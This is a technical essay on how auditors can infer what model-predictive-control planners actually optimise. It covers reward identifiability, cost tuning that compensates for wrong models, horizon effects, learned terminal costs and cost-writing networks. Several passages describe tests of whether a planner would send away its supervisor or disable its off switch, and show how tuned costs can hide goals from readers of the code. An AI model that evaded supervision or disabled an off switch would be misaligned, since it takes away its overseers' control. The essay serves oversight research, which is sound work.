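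They also tested what an observer could learn from a single maze of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best combination of maze and standard inference method gave an estimate wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Some layouts reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a reward learned in one small grid also works in another, but a reward learned in the second grid can fail in the first.

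### Why a planner is a good subject

An auditor who can run a planner has nearly the control that Amin and Singh thought unrealistic. The planner's model is a separate component, so the auditor can replace it with one in which doors jam, corridors loop back or a single action can lead to any state. The auditor can also change the discount and start the system in states it would rarely reach. These changes leave the cost function as it was, and the auditor knows the new model exactly because they wrote it. A reactive network has no such model to replace, so its auditor has to build a real or simulated environment and observe how the network responds.

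The auditor can also test whether the objective rewards the absence of supervisors, by using a model in which the robot can send the supervisor home at a penalty of 1. If the planner chooses that action, some part of the objective favours being unsupervised. Anyone could find a term labelled "no supervisor" by reading the code, but this experiment would also work if the preference were encoded in a neural network that scores camera images.

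Most planners choose a single best action, so they don't produce the frequencies that Cao and his co-authors rely on. But the auditor can get more informative data by forcing each possible first action in turn, letting the planner optimise the rest, and recording the total reward. At B in the chain, under the original reward, moving scores 2 and waiting one step before moving scores 1.8. Under the shaped reward, they score −3 and −3.2. The gap of 0.2, which determines the robot's behaviour, is the same under both rewards, but the shaped totals are lower by 5, which is the potential of B.

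*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a complete set of such scores distinguishes rewards that differ only by potential shaping, even in a single environment. The auditor could already read the reward in the code, so this test is mainly useful for checking that the planner optimises the reward the code appears to contain.

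These experiments have limits. If a neural network computes part of the cost, an invented environment may produce states unlike any in its training data, and its output may mean little. A component such as LeCun's configurator might adjust the cost to suit the new environment, breaking the assumption that the reward stays the same. A solver that works well with the real model may find poor plans in the invented one.

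### How much ambiguity an auditor can accept

Some ambiguity about the objective may not matter, as with the heating plan. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for this, which is to check whether the rewards that cannot be distinguished using a source of evidence would all serve a given purpose equally well.

Besides shaping, they identify an ambiguity that arises when rewards depend on chance outcomes. Suppose a robot can wait, which earns nothing, or try to cross a plank, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise lands it in a ditch. A reward of 10 for crossing and −40 for the ditch averages 9 − 4 = 5. A reward of zero for crossing and 50 for the ditch also averages 5. The robot tries to cross under either reward, so an observer can't tell whether the ditch is a penalty or a prize. If the plank rots and the chance of falling rises to a half, the averages become −15 and 25,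 so the robot waits if the ditch is a penalty and tries to cross if it is a prize.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can affect every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. For those actions, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on both the action and its outcome.

How much each kind of ambiguity matters to the auditor of an ordinary planner depends on what the auditor wants to do:

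| Purpose | Shaping | Same average, different outcomes | Overall scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the best actions in the same environment | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Predict them under a new discount | can mislead | harmless | harmless |
| Predict them under a new model | can mislead if the reward is stored by action | can mislead | harmless |
| Work out how large a new penalty must be | harmless | harmless | can mislead |

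Evidence other than behaviour can narrow the set of possible rewards. Many developers infer a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with a certain pattern of random mistakes contain more information than perfect ones. People make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, so the error rate shows how much better one option is than the other. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order, which may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, because the size of a possible loss then matters.

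Rolland and his colleagues also show exactly when an observer can predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. The prediction is safe if the observer would learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent there, much as a linear-quadratic planner's actions are predictable inside the hull of the observed states. In one test, an agent moved around a grid while a wind it could not control pushed it about. The researchers could not have identified its reward however long they watched, but after seeing agents under four different distributions of wind, they could find the best policy for any other distribution.

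Another test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The equations had a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. The researchers could still predict the firm's choices in a third environment with larger shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could identify it exactly. An auditor who can read the terms in a planner's cost function has the same kind of advantage.

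Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a reward may fail the test even though the resulting error would be tiny. They propose calculating the answer to a given question under every reward that fits the evidence, then giving the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. The size of that largest possible error measures how uninformative the evidence is for that question.

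In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. An observer who doesn't know these values has six pieces of evidence about her preferences and must estimate how much more she would value a policy of always steering right along a road than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39, and the rewards that fit the evidence imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick one of the fitting rewards, so their estimates could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

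An auditor concerned with safety would look at the ends of that range as well as the midpoint. Suppose the range shows how much a planner would gain by disabling its off switch. If the gain is negative under every reward that fits the evidence, the auditor can expect the planner to leave the switch alone without knowing which reward is the true one. If the range runs from −0.62 to 1.02, as it did for Alice, the midpoint is of little use because the auditor cannot tell whether the planner has a reason to disable the switch.

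## When the cost is tuned to make up for a wrong model

An auditor can work out which cost a planner minimises by rerunning it with new models and discounts. That cost may still not be what the designers wanted, even if the solver is perfect and nobody has hidden anything. Every predictive model is somewhat wrong, and engineers often find it easier to adjust the cost until the machine performs well than to repair the model. The adjusted cost then mixes the goal with a correction for the model's errors, as with the cart whose wheels slipped, and an auditor can't tell from the formula which part is which.

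### A cart in the wind

Suppose the designers want the cart at the zero mark and don't care how much effort it uses. A steady wind pushes it 1 metre to the right at every step, so a move of u takes it from x to x + u + 1. The planner's model leaves out the wind and predicts x + u. If the cost is (x + u)², the planner chooses u = −x. This would put the cart on the mark in still air, but the wind leaves it 1 metre to the right of the mark. At the next step the cart moves 1 metre to the left and the wind pushes it back.

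The designers could add the wind to the model, or they could leave the model alone and change the cost to (x + u + 1)². This cost is lowest when the predicted position is −1, so the planner chooses u = −x − 1, and the wind carries the cart onto the mark. The cart now does what its designers want, but its written cost has a target of −1, where nobody wants the cart to be and where it never ends up.

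An auditor could try to catch this by inferring the target from the cart's movements. If the auditor uses the planner's own model, every move appears to end at −1, so the inferred target is −1, the same as in the code. If the auditor's model includes the wind, the inferred target is zero. The two differ because the −1 in the code refers to a predicted position, and the planner's predictions are always off by a metre.

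An auditor therefore has to read the cost and the model together, and engineers have to maintain them that way. If someone later adds the wind to the model but keeps the tuned target, the planner will accurately steer the cart to −1. The cart will also stop at −1 if the wind drops and nobody changes the code.

### Gros and Zanon's theorem

Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitable correction exists for a very wide range of model errors. Let L(s, a) be the intended stage cost of taking action a in state s, and let V* be the real system's value function. The total cost of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards is

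Q*(s, a) = L(s, a) + γE[V*(actual next state)]

where E stands for the expected value and γ is the discount factor. Gros and Zanon replace the stage cost with

L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(predicted next state)]

and use V* as the terminal cost. A planner with these costs chooses the best action for the real system, whatever its horizon and however wrong its model, as long as V* stays finite along the predicted path.

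Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the new cost contains:

L̂(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ(E[V*(actual next state)] − E[V*(predicted next state)])

The correction is the amount by which the model underestimates the costs still to come.

The proof adds up the tuned costs over a plan. If the model predicts a single path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the total is

[Q*(s₀, a₀) − γV*(s₁)] + γ[Q*(s₁, a₁) − γV*(s₂)] + … + γᴺV*(s_N)

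The last V* with a minus sign cancels the terminal cost. Grouping each of the others with the Q* that follows it gives

Q*(s₀, a₀) + γ[Q*(s₁, a₁) − V*(s₁)] + γ²[Q*(s₂, a₂) − V*(s₂)] + …

Since s₀ is the system's actual state, the first term is lowest for the best action. Each bracket is how much more the chosen action costs than the best action in a predicted state, so it is never negative and is zero when the planner chooses the best action. The planner can therefore minimise every term at once by choosing the best action in each state along the path. The model may predict the wrong states, but MPC carries out only the first action, which depends on the actual state.

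The terms in the sum cancel much as they do in potential shaping, where both terms come from the same path and only a constant remains. Here, though, one term uses the actual next state and the other uses the predicted one, so the difference between them remains in the cost.

For the cart in the wind, take γ = 1 and an intended stage cost of x², charged on the current position. One move brings the cart to the mark and further moves can keep it there, so V*(x) = x². The tuned stage cost is

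x² + (x + u + 1)² − (x + u)² = x² + 2(x + u) + 1

This looks like a penalty for distance from zero combined with a mild preference for the left. Over a whole plan, however, it adds up to the starting value of x² plus (predicted position + 1)² for every later step, so the plan is to go to −1 and stay there. The real cart goes to zero and has to push 1 metre to the left at every step to stay there.

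If the model is exact, it predicts the actual next state, so the correction is zero and the tuned cost equals the intended one. Some inexact models also need no meaningful correction. For example, under Gros and Zanon's formulas for linear systems with quadratic costs, a model that ignores gusts blowing the cart left and right changes the cost only by a constant if the gusts average out to zero.

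Other errors can make the cost unrecognisable. In one of their examples, the next position is x + u, as for the cart in still air, and the intended stage cost is x² + 2u². The best policy is to halve the distance to the mark at every step. They then use a model that predicts 2x + u, as if the distance doubled by itself before each move. The tuned stage cost becomes

−5x² − 4xu + 2u²

The weight on distance has gone from 1 to −5, so a reader would think the planner was trying to get away from the mark. It still halves the distance at every step, but only because it has a terminal cost of 2x². If the planner instead had to bring its predictions to zero over an infinite horizon, it would move by −4x/3, and the real cart would overshoot the mark by a third of its previous distance.

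Tuning can also change the planner's limits. If there were a wall half a metre to the left of the mark, the cart in the wind would never touch it, but a planner whose code forbids predicted positions below −0.5 could not choose the plan that ends at −1. To let the cart reach the mark, the engineers would have to move the written limit to −1.5, where there is no wall. Gros and Zanon therefore let learning adjust limits that involve the state, but keep limits on actions alone fixed. An auditor of such a planner can rely on the maximum steering angle written in the code, but the written minimum distance from a wall may differ from the real one.

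### What learning does to the weights

Engineers can rarely use the formula directly, because calculating Q* and V* requires an accurate description of the real system. Gros and Zanon therefore use reinforcement learning. Before each action, the planner predicts the total cost. After the action, the learning procedure compares this prediction with the cost incurred plus the planner's new prediction from the state the system reached. It then changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that should reduce the difference. It adjusts weights that express preferences in the same way as numbers that describe the machine.

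They tested this on a simulated evaporator, whose product had to reach a minimum concentration. The temperature and composition of the incoming material fluctuated, but the planner's model treated them as constant. After tuning, the planner kept the concentration further above the minimum, and the operating cost fell by about 7 per cent. When the researchers removed the fluctuations so that the model matched the simulated plant, tuning left the parameters essentially unchanged, as the theorem would suggest.

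*Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examines tuned weights in a driving simulator, where the cost is a weighted sum of features such as speed, collisions and distance from the centre of a lane. For each scenario, an evolutionary search tried 85 sets of weights, ran the planner with each, and scored the resulting journey by the intended cost.

| Scenario | Change to the written cost | Fall in the intended cost |
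|---|---|---|
| A slow car is ahead in the same lane | adds a penalty for driving in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| The car must move right, but another car is in the way | lowers the collision penalty and raises the penalty for being far from the right lane | 24% |
| A slow car ahead is between two lanes and will pick one | lowers the penalty for driving on the line and raises the penalty for driving slowly | 49% |

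The planner's model of the car's motion was accurate in these tests. The tuned weights made up for other weaknesses, including a short horizon and a solver that stopped at local optima. Jain and colleagues then simulated wind blowing across the road without adding it to the model. In all three scenarios, the search found a cost function that did about as well as the one tuned in still air.

The search scored every journey with the original collision penalty, even though the second cost has a lower one. Anyone reading the second cost would wrongly think that the designers had become less worried about crashes. The lower penalty helped the solver find a plan in which the car slowed down, let the other car pass and then changed lanes. The researchers varied only the starting positions and speeds, so their tests don't show whether the tuned cost would be safe in very different traffic. Even with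 this limited variation, costs tuned on fewer than five starting states in the third scenario often did worse on new ones than the intended cost.

In theory, a search like this could produce a cost that only penalises departures from the best actions. Jain and colleagues mention this possibility but dismiss it as impractical, because someone would already have to know the best actions. An auditor could learn from such a cost how the system behaves but not why, as with the cost (u + Lx)² that Zanon and Bemporad derived from an existing controller.

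In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) tuned the cost and the model together for a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Learning raised the weights on the terminal cost and on joint torques, and slightly lowered the penalty for a swinging foot that strays from its planned path. In six trials with sideways pushes and a twist, the robot settled 31 per cent faster than with hand-tuned weights. Most other measures improved by 1 to 7 per cent, but errors in linear momentum grew by 1 per cent.

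Cai and colleagues write that learning within a planner's structure keeps the planner interpretable. This is true of the structure, because a reader can still find the term for the swinging foot and see what it measures. The weight on that term is harder to interpret. The researchers think the lower penalty gives the planner more freedom to keep its balance, so the lower weight doesn't show that they care less about where the foot goes.

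Tuning can even make a planner pursue a goal that has no term in its cost formula. In *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2026) tuned a planner for a simulated drone. They added a penalty for the propellers' energy use to the performance measure but not to the planner's cost formula. Adjusting the formula's existing weights brought the total on the performance measure to 10,594.67, close to the lowest achievable total of 10,589.24. An auditor of the planner would find no term for energy, although the developers had tuned it to save energy.

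### What an untouched cost gives up

Designers could avoid all this by writing down the intended cost and not tuning it. How much performance they would lose depends largely on the model. *Learning-based MPC from Big Data Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sawant, Anand and colleagues, 2023) compared three planners on simulated tasks with steadily worse initial models. The first planner kept its original cost, which was the intended cost or a close equivalent. The second kept the same model but learned new cost weights, and the third learned both the weights and the model.

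To find the weights, the researchers estimated V* with a neural network from 500 recorded runs of 100 steps each, then fitted a quadratic cost to Gros and Zanon's formula. In the simplest task, steering a moving point to a target, the planner with the original cost did worse as the model's errors grew. The tuned cost made up for small errors but not large ones, because a quadratic couldn't represent the correction that large errors needed. The planner that learned both stayed close to the best possible performance throughout.

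The other two tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. Tuned costs again made up for moderate model errors, including errors of up to 0.5 in the pendulum's mass and length, whose true values were both 1. With a very poor initial model, even the planner that learned both the cost and the model performed worse, though it still did better than the planner with the untuned cost.

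Sawant and colleagues fixed the target and let learning change only the weights around it, penalising large departures from the weights' initial values. An auditor could therefore still trust the target in the code. But this restriction also limits what tuning can correct. The cart in the wind would still have missed the mark by a metre, however heavily the cost penalised distance from zero.

A more accurate model reduces the need for tuning but may not remove it. Zuliani and colleagues tested planners on random linear systems with a five-step horizon, tight limits on the action and an initial model that was off by 30 per cent. They measured how far each planner's cost exceeded that of an ideal controller that knew the system and every future disturbance.

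| Planner | Average cost above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Intended stage cost, initial model | 815% |
| Intended stage cost, model fitted to data, calculated terminal cost | about 195% |
| Tuned costs and tuned model | 30% |
| Tuned costs, model fitted to data | 11% |

Fitting the model and calculating a suitable terminal cost removed most of the excess, but tuning the costs removed much more. Part of that gain may have come from the terminal cost, which they tuned together with the stage cost. Unlike Sawant and colleagues, they got better results when they didn't tune the model for performance. In those cases they always used the latest model fitted to the data, whereas the fixed model in the earlier study stayed wrong. They attribute their better results to having fewer numbers to tune, which made good settings easier to find.

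This helps an auditor, who can then treat the model as an attempt at accurate prediction and look for corrections in the cost. But fitting a good model isn't always possible. In a simulated car race, the bends in the track affected the car like a wind that the model left out, and Zuliani and colleagues had to keep the inaccurate model. Tuning reduced the cost from 380 to 247, while the lowest achievable was 210.

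### Learning the parts separately

Banker and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining learning with MPC. In the all-in-one approach, a single learning procedure adjusts any part of the planner when doing so improves performance. In the modular approach, engineers fit the model to data so that it predicts well, and separately train a value function as the terminal cost. They write the stage cost and constraints by hand and do not tune them, so each part keeps its ordinary meaning.

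In their example of the all-in-one approach, Banker and colleagues keep the cost fixed and tune only the model of a linear system. Over 100 runs, the planner's performance approached the optimum while its model moved further from the real system. They conclude that the parts of such a planner are "not necessarily interpretable in isolation". An auditor who checked only the cost would have found it unchanged, because the tuning had altered the model's predictions instead.

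In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why a planner's performance may not match how accurately its model predicts. Developers usually fit a model to predict the most likely future, which doesn't guarantee good decisions. Anand and colleagues derive the conditions a model must meet for the decisions based on it to be optimal, and argue that developers need to tailor models to those decisions. This gives auditors a reason not to assume that a high-performing planner's model describes the world accurately.

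Banker and colleagues illustrate the modular approach with a simulated chemical reactor. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached the desired concentration but broke the operating limits on the way. A conventional planner respected the limits but never reached the concentration. A planner given the value function from the reinforcement learning reached the concentration and stayed within the limits. Nobody had adjusted this planner's limits to improve performance, so they still meant what they appeared to mean.

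Banker and colleagues acknowledge that this clarity has drawbacks. Writing stage costs and constraints by hand can be tedious. Training the value function safely requires a good simulator, which is expensive and doesn't exist for every system, and a value function that works in the simulator may produce bad plans on the real system. A neural network value function can also trap the solver in local optima or take too long to evaluate.

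The modular approach may also perform worse than tuning the cost. In the scenario with a slow car ahead, Jain and colleagues also tried the intended cost with a learned terminal cost, which is close to the modular approach. This reduced the intended cost by 60 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the tuned stage cost. The planner in the second row of the table from Zuliani and colleagues is also roughly modular, and its excess cost was far higher than that of the tuned planner. That comparison probably overstates the loss of performance, because the calculated terminal cost ignored the limits on the action, and a learned value function might have done better.

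The all-in-one approach also has safety problems. Banker and colleagues point out that a model tuned for performance may predict badly, which makes it harder for the planner to keep the real system within its limits. The modular approach therefore seems worth a considerable loss of performance when a machine could hurt someone, but it may not be when the worst failure is a higher electricity bill.

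### Keeping the correction where an auditor can see it

Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*. Their planner sets the temperature of the water that a simulated heating station sends to five groups of consumers. The main cost is the price of electricity multiplied by the power used, and learning never changes it. A separate tuning term, which starts at zero, can add penalties on temperatures and flows, and a similar term can add safety margins to the limits.

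Software compares the system's recent efficiency, costs, demand and violations of limits with 35 days of good operation. If the results stay abnormal for three days, the tuning terms begin to be adjusted through learning. This restored acceptable performance when the water left the station one degree cooler than the planner had specified, and when demand moved slightly outside the range of the model's training data. When demand moved much further outside that range, tuning failed. The software then fitted a new model and reset the tuning terms to zero.

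The planner still minimises the sum of the main cost and the tuning term, so an auditor has to read both. But the intended cost remains in the code, and the auditor can tell from a non-zero tuning term that a correction is in force. The reset also prevents the problem in the example of the cart in the wind, where the target would have stayed at −1 after someone repaired the model. Collecting the data to refit the model may disrupt the heating supply or even require a temporary shutdown, so Mallick and colleagues don't refit it at the first sign of trouble.

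If developers have merged the correction into the cost, an auditor may still be able to separate the two. Training needs a fixed measure of performance, so the training code often still contains the intended cost even if the planner no longer does. The auditor can subtract the intended cost from the tuned cost and check whether the difference matches the correction in Gros and Zanon's formula. Sawant and colleagues used the same formula to choose their weights, so the calculation is feasible at least for small systems.

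For the cart in the wind, the difference is 2(x + u) + 1, exactly what a wind of 1 metre per step requires. If the tuned cost also contained a reward of 3 for stopping near a particular shed, the wind would not explain it, and the auditor could ask the designers what it was for. Results from a real planner would rarely be this clean. The auditor would have to estimate V* from data, and errors in that estimate would add other differences. Tuning may also have made up for a short horizon or a weak solver, as it did in the driving simulator. An unexplained difference would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of an unwanted goal.

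## Preferences held outside the written stage cost

Two planners with the same untuned stage cost can still behave as if they had different goals, because the plan each one chooses also depends on its horizon, terminal cost, treatment of limits, solver and the network that encodes camera images. An auditor can read some of these as easily as the stage cost, but others are large neural networks, which are harder to read.

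### How far ahead the planner looks

As the cart showed earlier, a one-step planner with q = r = 1 behaves exactly like an infinitely far-sighted one with q = 0.5 and r = 1. To see why, write the far-sighted planner's value function as px². At each move it minimises

q(x + u)² + u² + p(x + u)² = (q + p)(x + u)² + u²

This is the one-step cost with a weight of q + p, so the two planners act alike if q + p = 1. The minimum of the expression is then x²/2, which is also the value function, so p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. Half of the far-sighted planner's pull towards the mark comes from its stage cost and half from the costs it expects later.

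The same steps work for any weight. If a one-step planner has a written weight of w, an observer who assumes an infinite horizon will infer w²/(1 + w). This shrinks small weights by a far larger proportion than large ones. Suppose a one-step planner moves two carts on separate tracks, with weights of 1 and 0.1. The observer infers 0.5 and about 0.009, and concludes that the first cart's position matters 55 times as much as the second's, when in the code it matters ten times as much.

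Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, found a larger distortion. They wanted to explain black-box controllers by fitting a linear-quadratic cost to their behaviour, and they tested this method on planners whose weights they already knew. Their system had two inputs and two state variables that affected each other. They recorded 30 runs of 30 steps with slightly noisy measurements, once with a planning horizon of ten steps and once with five. Then they looked for the cost that would lead a planner with a 30-step horizon to produce the same runs.

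| | Weight on first variable | Weight on second variable | Off-diagonal entry linking the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the planner | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Recovered, horizon 10 | 0.265 | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Recovered, horizon 5 | 0.014 | 0.041 | −0.02 |

The recovered input weights were close to their written value of 1 in both cases. With a horizon of ten, an auditor who compared the recovered cost with the code would find a good match. With a horizon of five, the auditor would think the second variable mattered about three times as much as the first, the reverse of what the code specifies. The cart's formula can shrink weights but can't reverse their order, so the reversal must come from how the two variables interact. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation because, with two inputs and two state variables, the policy supplies four numbers, enough to pass the counting test of Jin and colleagues.

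Both sets of weights are useful. When Porcari and colleagues put the recovered weights into a linear-quadratic regulator, it followed the five-step planner's path more closely than a regulator with the written weights did. Someone forecasting this planner with a long-horizon model would therefore do better with the recovered weights. But if the planner's owners lengthened its horizon to ten steps, only the written weights would still be right.

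The second test used a motorized pendulum, which the planner had to hold at a chosen angle. The written weights were 1,000 on the angle, 100 on the speed and 1 on the motor's effort. The planner's horizon was five steps of a fiftieth of a second, or a tenth of a second in total. Near the upright position, the recovered weights were about 12 on the angle and 28 on the speed, with an off-diagonal entry of 18. Near the horizontal, they were about 13, 19 and 12. The same written cost therefore led to different recovered weights in the two positions, and in both, speed seemed to matter more than the angle.

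Porcari and colleagues interpret the large off-diagonal entries as a sign that the controller accounts for interactions between angle and speed. When they forced those entries to zero, the result matched the pendulum's motion less well. The exact numbers are uncertain, however, because other matrices might fit about as well. The pendulum has one input and two state variables, so its policy supplies only two numbers near each position, while the recovered matrix has three unknown entries.

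An auditor who can run the planner can test for horizon effects by repeating the inference at several horizons. If the recovered weights approach the written ones as the horizon grows, as they did here between five and ten steps, the horizon explains the difference. A complete plan can also reveal a horizon effect, because the gain usually changes from step to step, as it did for the two-step cart. Reiter and colleagues note an exception when the planner's terminal cost is the true value function. With a terminal cost of 0.618x², the value function for equal weights, the cart's gain would be 0.618 at every step, whatever the horizon.

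Someone outside the company that runs the planner may not know the horizon. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing it and that allows for actions that have reached their limits. Most earlier methods for infinite horizons handled only linear systems without such limits.

### What the planner adds after the last step

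The ideal terminal cost would be the value function, but engineers can rarely calculate it, so many train a neural network, like the critic in LeCun's architecture, to estimate it.

The network's estimate can make up most of a plan's score. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner that learned 104 simulated control tasks, from opening doors to making a robot dog run. The planner adds up the predicted rewards for the next three steps, then adds a network's estimate of all later reward. On one large group of tasks the discount factor was 0.99. If every step earned the same reward, the network's estimate would account for about 97 per cent of a plan's score on those tasks. The rewards for the three planned steps also come from a network, which predicts the reward that the designers used in training. To find a readable stage cost, an auditor would have to look in the training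 code.

The estimate can make up a large share of the score and still have little influence on the plan. If it added the same amount to every plan, it would change nothing. It affects behaviour when it favours some final states over others. Suppose the one-step cart has equal weights of 1 and a badly trained terminal cost of 5(x − 6)², which is lowest at 6 metres. Setting the derivative to zero gives a next position of (x + 30)/7, so the cart comes to rest 5 metres from the mark, even though the position term in its stage cost is lowest at zero.

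Lengthening the horizon would reveal this. With the same terminal cost, the cart comes to rest at about 2.3 metres with a two-step horizon and at 0.9 metres with a three-step one, because the stage cost applies more often while the terminal cost still applies only once. If a system's resting point shifts whenever its horizon changes, the auditor should examine the terminal cost.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the error in TD-MPC2's value estimates by comparing the network's value for the starting states with the average return over 100 runs of the policy it was meant to evaluate. The network overestimated the value by 15 per cent for a one-legged hopper that only had to stand, and by 231 per cent for a trotting dog with 36 controls. For two tasks with a 61-control humanoid, it overestimated by 746 and 2,159 per cent. In the difficult tasks, further training did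 not bring the estimate close to the true value.

They trace the problem to a mismatch in the training data. The planner chooses which states the system visits, but the network has to estimate values for a separate learned policy, which would visit different ones. Training therefore doesn't correct overestimates for states the planner avoids. They illustrate this with a small graph that has two possible endings, one of which the network overrates. A one-step planner that starts on the left always takes the better ending and earns 10. It never visits the overrated ending, so training never corrects the estimate. When the planner starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse ending. An auditor who saw only good performance from familiar starting points would have had no warning of this.

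Planning ahead reduces a system's dependence on the network, but perhaps not by much. Lin and colleagues prove that it multiplies this dependence by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount and H is the planning horizon. With a discount of 0.99 and a horizon of three steps, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2 per cent. To remedy this, they keep the learned policy close to what the planner does, a change that takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly improved performance on the humanoid tasks.

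Auditors can repeat the comparison between estimated and actual returns, and should include states the planner rarely chooses. They should also check whether the planner uses the network only at the end of the plan. In *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a vehicle's planner applies a learned value function at every waypoint, so the network also serves as a stage cost. Some terminal costs are easier to inspect. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Hatch and Boots, 2021) builds one from the intermediate results of an ordinary route planner, so an auditor can compare the estimated cost of reaching the goal with the routes that produced it.

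### Limits that have become prices

When engineers soften a limit into a penalty, how strictly the planner respects it depends on what it could gain by crossing it.

Suppose the cart should stay at least 5 metres from the mark, and the planner adds a penalty of ρ for each metre it goes past that line. Starting at 8 metres with equal weights, the cart would go to 4 metres without the penalty. At the 5-metre line, moving closer reduces the rest of the cost at a rate of 4 per metre. If ρ is 2, the cart stops at 4.5 metres. If ρ is 5, it stops at the line, as it would with a hard limit. But if it starts at 6 metres, the rate at the line is 8 per metre, and the cart goes to 4.25 metres despite the same penalty of 5. An auditor who had tested the cart only from 8 metres with ρ at 5 would have mistaken the penalty for a hard limit.

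The saving at the line is the limit's multiplier in the optimality conditions. An auditor can therefore check a penalty of this kind by restoring the hard limit, solving the planning problem in many different states and recording the largest multiplier. If ρ is larger than that, the softened limit behaves like a hard one in those states. The test has to include states where breaking the limit would bring an unusually large saving. If the penalty is on the square of the violation, no finite weight is enough. With a weight of 100, the cart that starts at 8 metres still stops about 2 centimetres past the line.

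A limit can also be soft during training and hard afterwards. In Lawrence, Banker and Mesbah (2025), *MPCritic*, the planner's limits on the state become a penalty with a constant weight ρ while the system learns, and the complete planner can enforce them once it is in use. This saves computing time because the system does not have to solve the full planning problem at every training step. Lawrence and colleagues describe the structure of model, cost and constraints as interpretable, and an auditor would find the limits in the finished planner. But any terminal cost learned during training comes from a system that was only penalized for breaking those limits, so the auditor would also want to see ρ.

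### A network that writes the cost

In some designs, a neural network produces the entire cost function and replaces it at every decision. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built to race drones through gates. The network receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the corner positions of the next two gates. It then calculates the coefficients of a quadratic cost, with one weight and one linear term for each state variable and each control input at each predicted step. A planner uses a model of the drone's physics to find the sequence of actions that minimises that cost, then carries out the first action. The cycle repeats 50 times a second.

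The network learns to set these coefficients through reinforcement learning, using a simple reward. It receives 10 points for passing a gate, 10 for finishing, and minus 10 for a crash. Otherwise, the reward is the progress made towards the next gate minus a small penalty for rapid rotation. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward during training. The planner limits the drone's inputs but not its state, so it has no rule against flying into a gate and avoids gates only through the costs that the network sets.

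The planner helps the system handle unfamiliar disturbances. In simulation, drones were hit by a gust with a force of 1.5 times their weight, which they had not encountered in training. The combined system completed 83 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for a network that chose actions directly and none for a conventional planner that followed a precomputed path. On a real track, the combined system's lap time was 5.40 seconds, almost the same as the direct network's 5.39.

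This robustness comes from the physics model and the input limits, and it doesn't make the drone's goal easier to read. An auditor could stop the system at any moment, print the cost and see which velocity or orientation gave the lowest value, but the cost might be different a fiftieth of a second later. Romero and colleagues observe that when the drone passes a gate, the region to which the critic assigns the highest value quickly shifts towards the next one. They describe this as a form of switching between modes that the cost-writing network makes possible. The rule for when to switch is in the network's weights, and so is everything else that persists from one cost to the next.

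In principle, such a network could choose the action itself and leave the planner nothing to decide. To select the action c, it could output the cost (u − c)², which the planner would minimize by returning c. Each of these costs is easy to read, but together they are a reactive policy in a different notation, like the costs that Zanon and Bemporad derived from existing controllers. The bounds on the racing drone's coefficients restrict its network's ability to do this, and the results in the gust suggest that the drone's planner does more than return an action the network has already chosen.

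Romero and colleagues do examine whether people can interpret their system. When a planner has a short horizon, the cost on the last step should account for what happens afterwards, so they asked whether the coefficients of that cost reflect the critic's estimates. They simplified the task to hovering at a point, with a quadratic reward and a horizon of two steps. They collected 524,288 samples of the cost coefficients and the slope and curvature of the critic's value function, and trained a single linear layer to predict the coefficients from the slope and curvature. The predictions were highly accurate. When they repeated the test with random data, the layer could not predict the coefficients at all.

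This is good evidence that the written cost carries the same information as the critic, at least near a hover. It also suggests that the system's apparent stage cost is largely a terminal cost. But it explains one trained network in terms of another, so an auditor still needs to know which states the critic assigns high value. Control theory also already predicts this result for hovering, because a drone close to a hover behaves almost like a linear system with a quadratic cost. The experiment doesn't show whether the relationship holds at 21 metres per second in the middle of a turn, where an auditor would need it most.

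Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) made the method ten to a hundred times faster in *CA-AC-MPC* and repeated the claim that it retains the interpretability of MPC. Their description of the algorithm shows that this interpretability is limited, because the trained network generates new stage costs from the observed state before each planning problem begins.

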